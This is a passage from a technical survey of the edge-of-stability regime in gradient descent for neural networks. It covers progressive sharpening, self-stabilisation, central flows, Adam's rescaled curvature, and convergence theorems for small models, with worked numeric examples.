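The paper gives no value for q, and the step size depends heavily on it. With b = 512, 12 layers and q = 10, the formula gives a step size of about 10⁻¹⁹. The estimate also treats q as independent of depth, but the degree of the curvature polynomial can rise with the number of layers, as it does in Mu and Klabjan's bound, because the gradient contains a product with one factor for each later block. The formula is therefore a more reliable guide to how the step size depends on width than to how it depends on depth.

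## Steps so large that the loss goes up and down

Almost every guarantee so far requires steps small enough to lower the loss each time. Full-batch gradient descent on neural networks usually doesn't meet this condition. With a constant step size η in the range used in practice, the sharpness rises to about 2/η, the classical limit, and then stays near it. The loss increases on many individual steps but decreases over longer stretches. Several theorems now establish convergence in this regime, called the edge of stability, mostly for very small models and for starting points close to a minimum.

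### The first systematic measurements

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) named the regime and measured it on many networks in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. In their basic example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons by full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tracked the sharpness. They used η = 0.01, for which the classical limit on the sharpness is 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, moving farther each time. For about 215 steps the oscillations were too small to affect the loss much, and then the loss spiked. The run would have diverged on a quadratic, but here the loss resumed its fall, unevenly, and the sharpness settled at or just above the limit.

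The rise in sharpness before it reaches the limit 2/η is called progressive sharpening. With η = 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost the whole run without reaching 600. Another run used η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, then switched to η = 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300, so the larger step size had been keeping it from rising.

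The same pattern appeared with ten other combinations of architecture and activation, with a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and with deep linear networks. Under cross-entropy, however, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training, because the loss is almost flat on examples that the network classifies by a wide margin. Sharpening is also weaker in shallow or very wide networks and on easy tasks.

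Training is slow when the steps are small enough to avoid the edge of stability. For a VGG image classifier on the full CIFAR-10 training set, the sharpness along gradient flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable at that peak, a constant step size must be under 0.0009, which requires at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, training took 329 steps. Cohen and colleagues also tried setting η to the inverse of the current sharpness at every step, which made the loss fall steadily. A constant step size equal to the inverse of the initial sharpness worked clearly better, even though the loss often rose. Galli and colleagues later found a similar drawback in line search, where requiring the loss to fall at every step made the accepted steps smaller.

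### Momentum, minibatches and Adam

Momentum raises the limit on sharpness. Polyak's version, which adds up past gradients with weights that decay by a factor m per step, is stable on a quadratic up to a sharpness of (2 + 2m)/η, or 3.8/η for m = 0.9. In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness of networks trained this way levelled off at that value.

With minibatches, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches both lower it. The pattern is clearer with large batches. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 images, ten optimisers with different kinds of momentum, and dozens of step sizes. At large step sizes, the final sharpness was inversely proportional to the step size, with a constant that depended on the optimiser. At smaller step sizes, the curves for the different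 optimisers were nearly identical once Lee and Lee rescaled the step size by the total weight each optimiser gives to past gradients. This suggests that progressive sharpening comes from the network and the data, while the optimiser determines where it stops. They observed this on one dataset and did not prove it.

Adam also has an edge of stability, but it applies to the Hessian after each row is divided by Adam's divisor for that weight. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2022) found that in full-batch training, the largest eigenvalue of this matrix typically levels off at 38/η when the momentum parameter is 0.9. This is ten times the limit for Polyak momentum, because Adam averages past gradients instead of adding them up. Similar effects occurred with minibatches, especially large ones.

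Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, found that this eigenvalue can also stay well above the limit. The rescaled curvature along the direction of the current rescaled gradient stayed close to the limit instead. They explain this by a feedback loop. If that curvature is too high, the weights overshoot and the gradients grow, which increases Adam's divisor and shortens the steps. If it is too low, the gradients shrink and the steps lengthen.

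This feedback loop operates even on a quadratic, where plain gradient descent has none because the curvature is constant. For Adam without momentum, on a quadratic that curves in only one direction, Fong and Yang proved that the rescaled curvature cannot stay below the limit forever by any fixed margin, or above it, if the constant ε in the divisor is small enough. So with a constant step size, the loop that explains the edge also prevents the run from converging to the minimum, unless a step lands on it exactly. Near the minimum, the gradients would vanish and the divisor would shrink towards ε, pushing the rescaled curvature above the limit and driving the weights away again. Fong and Yang's result is weaker with momentum, because some runs can approach the minimum while the rescaled curvature is above the limit.

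### How oscillation finds a flatter minimum

For plain gradient descent, the two-weight network shows how a run can survive steps beyond the classical limit. Its loss is ½e², where e = uv − 1 is the error. One step moves the weights to u − ηev and v − ηeu. After squaring both and subtracting, the terms −2ηeuv cancel, which leaves

uₜ₊₁² − vₜ₊₁² = (1 − η²eₜ²)(uₜ² − vₜ²)

The identity that earlier sections used to bound the weights also determines which minimum the run reaches. At a minimum uv = 1, so (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4, and a smaller imbalance u² − v² means a lower sharpness. Gradient flow leaves the imbalance unchanged, so the starting point determines the final sharpness. A gradient descent step reduces the size of the imbalance when 0 < η|e| < √2. If η|e| is between 1 and √2, the imbalance also changes sign, so the smaller weight becomes the larger one. Above √2, the imbalance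 grows.

Small errors barely change the imbalance. With η = 0.1 and e = 0.05, a step multiplies the imbalance by 0.999975. But near a minimum, each step also multiplies the error by about 1 − η(u² + v²). If the sharpness is above 2/η, the error therefore alternates in sign and grows until it is large enough to reduce the imbalance noticeably. The table follows a run with η = 0.1 from (5, 0.21), close to the minimum (5, 0.2), where the sharpness is about 25 and the limit 2/η is 20.

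| Step | Error | Loss | Imbalance u² − v² | Sharpness at the minimum with this imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 24.96 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 24.94 | 25.0 |
| 8 | 1.28 | 0.82 | 24.62 | 24.7 |
| 10 | 2.66 | 3.55 | 23.36 | 23.4 |
| 12 | 4.09 | 8.38 | 18.90 | 19.0 |
| 14 | 2.16 | 2.34 | 13.41 | 13.6 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 12.68 | 12.8 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 12.67 | 12.8 |

The error is negative at the odd steps. The loss rises for twelve steps in a row, to more than 6,000 times its starting value. By then the valley is flat enough for the oscillation to die out, and the run converges to a minimum near (3.57, 0.28).

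This run crosses the edge once and does not stay there. It ends with a sharpness of 12.8, far below the limit of 20, because nothing pushes the sharpness up again. Deep networks usually finish just below 2/η, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that matrix factorisation and two-layer networks often finish further below it. They constructed a simple function on which they proved that gradient descent, from starting points in a large local region, ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. The function is built on u²v² instead of uv, which corresponds to four layers in which pairs of weights are equal.

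### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained the drop in sharpness for general losses. Write S for the sharpness and q for the top eigenvector, and suppose that the weights are a distance x from the valley floor in the direction q. The gradient there is approximately

∇f + xSq + ½x²∇S

with ∇f, S and ∇S taken at the valley floor. The second term drives the oscillation. It changes sign whenever x does, so over two steps it roughly cancels. The third term comes from the third derivatives of the loss and contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. A descent step subtracts it, which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the sharpness.

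Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Let a = −∇f·∇S, the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and let b = ‖∇S‖². Under simplifying assumptions, the two quantities evolve as

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(a − ½bxₜ²)

Progressive sharpening first makes y positive. The oscillation then grows until x² exceeds 2a/b, after which the sharpness falls. Once y is negative, the oscillation dies down and the cycle starts again.

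The imbalance identity is a special case. Along the valley of the two-weight network, a is zero. At a very unbalanced minimum, b is about 4S, so the second equation implies that the sharpness falls by about 4x² per step when ηS is close to 2. The identity gives the same amount, because e² is about Sx² and the imbalance is nearly S.

Damian and colleagues also proved a theorem that accounts for the neglected terms. It compares gradient descent with a path that uses the same update but returns after each step to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The loss falls steadily along this constrained path. Apart from the predicted oscillation, gradient descent stays near the path for on the order of 1/(η√a) steps. Near equilibrium, solutions of the two equations take about 4.4/(η√a) steps per cycle, so the guarantee holds for a time comparable to one cycle.

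The theorem assumes that only one eigenvalue has reached the limit and that progressive sharpening continues throughout. It also requires bounds on the third and fourth derivatives, which the authors checked numerically on small networks. Some of their experiments, especially those with logistic loss, violated these bounds and required a more general version of the equations. They state that their result does not prove convergence to a stationary point of the constrained problem. Proving this would require extending the comparison to longer periods or repeating it.

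### Central flows

The individual swings are hard to predict, particularly when several eigenvalues reach 2/η at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore modelled the average path. They averaged the gradient over the oscillation, which removes the term proportional to x, and obtained

dw/dt = −η[∇f + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average of x². They then chose the only value of σ² that keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η. It is 2a/b, the equilibrium value from self-stabilisation. The resulting central flow follows the negative gradient but removes the part that would increase the sharpness. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a matrix takes the place of σ², and when none are, the central flow reduces to gradient flow.

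This derivation is informal. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss never rises along the central flow and that it falls no faster than under gradient flow from the same weights. They did not prove that gradient descent stays near the central flow, and the evidence for that is experimental. In one run, which trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, one eigenvalue reached the limit at about step 2,900 and a second at about step 3,600. The weights stayed close to the central flow while moving far from gradient flow, and the central flow also predicted the size of the swings. With one eigenvalue at the limit, the predicted average training loss is the loss on the central flow plus σ²/η, which matched the smoothed loss curve.

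The prediction gets less accurate as the step size grows. Errors can also build up over long runs, and large spikes can make the prediction inaccurate. These two problems were more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss. The authors derived similar flows for RMSProp, but they analyzed only full-batch training.

### What forces the curvature towards 2/η

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stays near the limit once it gets there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, proposes a reason why it gets there from any start. The argument uses κₜ, the weighted average curvature along a step, which lies below 2/η exactly when the step lowers the loss. Let dₜ be the step itself. Adding up the exact loss changes over T steps gives

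Σ ‖dₜ‖² (2/η − κₜ) = 2(f(w₀) − f(w_T))

The right side is at most twice the difference between the starting loss and the lower bound on the loss. If the loss also stays bounded above and the squared step lengths add up to infinity, the average of κₜ, weighted by ‖dₜ‖², tends to 2/η.

The result depends mainly on the condition on the step lengths. In an ordinary converging run, the squared step lengths have a finite sum, and the average curvature need not approach 2/η. For example, on the quadratic 2x² with η = 0.4 and a start at x = 1, the squared step lengths add up to 4 and the average curvature is 4, although 2/η is 5.

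An average near 2/η also does not determine the final sharpness. In the two-weight run from (5, 0.21), the squared steps add up to about 13 and the starting loss is 0.00125, so the weighted average of κₜ is 19.9998, but the run ends at a minimum with sharpness 12.8. The identity constrains any run that keeps taking substantial steps, but it does not prove convergence or explain progressive sharpening during short, stable steps.

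### Convergence theorems for small models

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proves convergence for a class of losses of the form l(uv). Suppose that l has a minimum at z⋆ with l″(z⋆) > 0. The condition, with every derivative taken at z⋆, is

α = 3(l‴)² − l″·l⁗ > 0

In gradient descent on l alone, if η is slightly above 2/l″, the minimum repels nearby points, but a positive α makes them settle into a stable cycle of two points instead of diverging. If z is written as a product uv, the product behaves as if its step size were η(u² + v²), and the imbalance identity holds with l′(uv) in place of the error e. While the cycle continues, l′ is not zero, so the imbalance keeps shrinking and the effective step size falls. Once it is below 2/l″, the cycle ends and the run converges.

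For starts a little farther above the limit, Gan also computes the final sharpness:

2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/α, up to a smaller error

For the loss ¼(u²v² − 1)², a rescaled version of the one that Zhu and colleagues studied, α is 96 and the formula gives a final sharpness of 2/η − η/2. With η = 0.01 this is about 199.995, just below the limit of 200. For ½(uv − 1)², α is zero and the theorem does not apply, which fits the large gap in the run above. For cross-entropy with a target probability p strictly between 0 and 1, α is g²(2 − 6g), where g = p(1 − p). This is always positive, so the condition holds.

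The theorem requires a small step size, a product uv close to z⋆ and a starting sharpness only slightly above 2/η. It guarantees that suitable bounds on these quantities exist but does not give their values.

MacDonald and colleagues allow more weights but only one equation. They consider the squared loss of a model with one output on one example, so that the minima form a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the weight space. Near this surface, they split gradient descent into two parts. Across the surface the weights oscillate, and along it they perform gradient descent on the sharpness, with steps proportional to the squared size of the oscillation. The outcome depends on how η compares with 2/S⋆, where S⋆ is the sharpness at the flattest minimum:

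- Below 2/S⋆, any instability ends after finitely many steps, and the weights then converge geometrically to a minimum that is not the flattest.
- At exactly 2/S⋆, the oscillation never stops, but the weights converge to the flattest minimum at the rate of a power of the number of steps.
- Slightly above 2/S⋆, the weights converge geometrically to a two-step cycle around the flattest minimum.

On the two-weight network, the flattest minima are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their sharpness is 2, so the critical step size is 1. If the weights start equal and close to 1, then with η = 1 the loss after t steps is about 1/(8t), although it rises on every second step. With η = 1.1, gradient descent is stable but does not minimise the loss, because both weights end up alternating between 0.815 and 1.116, and the loss alternates between 0.057 and 0.030.

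Besides smoothness, the proof assumes that the sharpness is strongly convex along the surface near its flattest point and that a line through that point is invariant under gradient descent. MacDonald and colleagues verified these assumptions for a chain of linear layers with one weight each, also allowing activation functions that equal the identity near the relevant weights.

*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, June 2026) extends this picture to losses with any number of outputs. If the step size is exactly 2 divided by the sharpness at a minimum w⋆, gradient descent converges to some minimum from every start close enough to w⋆. The theorem assumes that the top eigenvalue is unique, that the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves the surface of minima, and that the sharpness changes along the surface at w⋆. It also assumes that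 the first Lyapunov coefficient, a combination of third and fourth derivatives that plays the role of α, is positive. On ½(uv − 1)² this coefficient is 16η/(u² + v²)², so the theorem covers every minimum where |u| and |v| differ.

The theorem proves only local convergence. The size of the neighbourhood is unknown, and the theorem does not show that training ever enters it. Gan cites earlier tests in which fully connected networks had a positive coefficient, and notes that no theory explains why.

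### Near the largest usable step size, the outcome is unpredictable

Liang and Montúfar proved that longer steps do not reliably find flatter minima on the two-weight network when η is close to the largest value that allows convergence, although these theorems might suggest otherwise. For any η below 1, a boundary separates the starts that converge from those that do not. Arbitrarily close to every point on this boundary, there are starts that lead to minima of every possible sharpness and others that lead to the saddle at the origin.

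Gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to a minimum with sharpness above 2/η. But if the start is drawn at random from a region around a boundary point, the final sharpness can land in any interval between 2 and 2/η, however small the region is, so measuring the starting weights more precisely does not narrow the range.

This happens because a long step folds the weight space over itself, so that distant points land on the same spot. For example, with η = 0.1, (√11, √11) and (−√11, −√11) both move to the origin in one step. Repeated folding mixes together the starting points that lead to different minima.

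With weight decay, a converging run ends at either the nearest or the farthest global minimum, and near some boundary points a tiny change in the starting weights switches it from one to the other. Liang and Montúfar give a step size, computed from the starting weights, below which almost every start converges. Below half that step size, the run always reaches the nearest minimum.

They found a similar transition in a three-layer ReLU network trained for 5,000 steps on two classes of CIFAR-10 with squared loss. At moderately large step sizes, the final sharpness was close to 2/η and changed smoothly with η. At still larger step sizes, it jumped between almost all values below 2/η. The proof does not cover this network, but the experiment suggests that training is orderly at the edge of stability and becomes chaotic at larger step sizes.

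### Logistic regression leaves the edge by itself

The gradient in logistic regression is globally Lipschitz, so the classical rule applies, but much larger steps also work. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024) proves that on linearly separable data, with a large constant step size, the loss goes up and down for a finite number of steps and then falls at every step.

Two examples are enough to see this. Multiply each input by its label, 1 or −1, and suppose that the results are (1, 0.2) and (−0.5, 0.2). The Lipschitz constant β is about 0.157, so the classical limit on η is 12.7. With η = 40 and both weights starting at zero, the loss takes these values:

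| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 2.31 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.036 |

The two inputs pull the first weight in opposite directions, which causes the oscillation. Both pull the second weight upwards, so it grows at every step, and eventually the classifier gets both examples right. On these data the curvature is at most 1.04 times the loss. Once the loss is below 0.048, the curvature is below 2/η = 0.05 on the whole sublevel set, so the loss falls at every later step, by the earlier argument for sublevel sets.

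In logistic regression, the minimum is at infinity, where the curvature vanishes, so any constant step size is eventually small enough for the local curvature. *Product-Stability* distinguishes this mechanism from self-stabilisation along a valley of minima and describes the edge of stability as a passing phase for this problem. Deep networks under cross-entropy may behave similarly late in training, when their sharpness drops, but the theorem does not cover them.

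### The distance to a deep network

The models l(uv) and those of MacDonald and colleagues have one nonzero Hessian eigenvalue at each minimum, because they fit a single number. A network with ten outputs that fits 5,000 images under squared loss can have up to 50,000 nonzero eigenvalues, and several of these reach 2/η during training. In the central-flows experiments, a vision transformer had three eigenvalues at 2/η simultaneously for part of training. With k eigenvalues at 2/η, the number of interacting quantities grows like k², and the motion is often chaotic. Damian and colleagues leave this case open. Gan's local theorem allows many nonzero eigenvalues at a minimum, but only the largest may reach 2/η.

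Except for logistic regression and the two-weight network, the convergence proofs also assume that gradient descent starts near a minimum, whereas deep networks reach the edge of stability while the loss is still high. They get there through progressive sharpening, which the theory of self-stabilisation assumes rather than derives. Damian and colleagues cite partial explanations of progressive sharpening for simple models, including a two-layer network, but Gan still lists its cause as unresolved in 2026.

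The proofs also assume three or more continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks lack, as well as a constant step size and exact gradients. In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness of ReLU networks also levelled off near 2/η, so the missing derivatives may matter more for the proofs than for training. Using minibatches instead of exact gradients does change training, since the sharpness then need not settle near 2/η.
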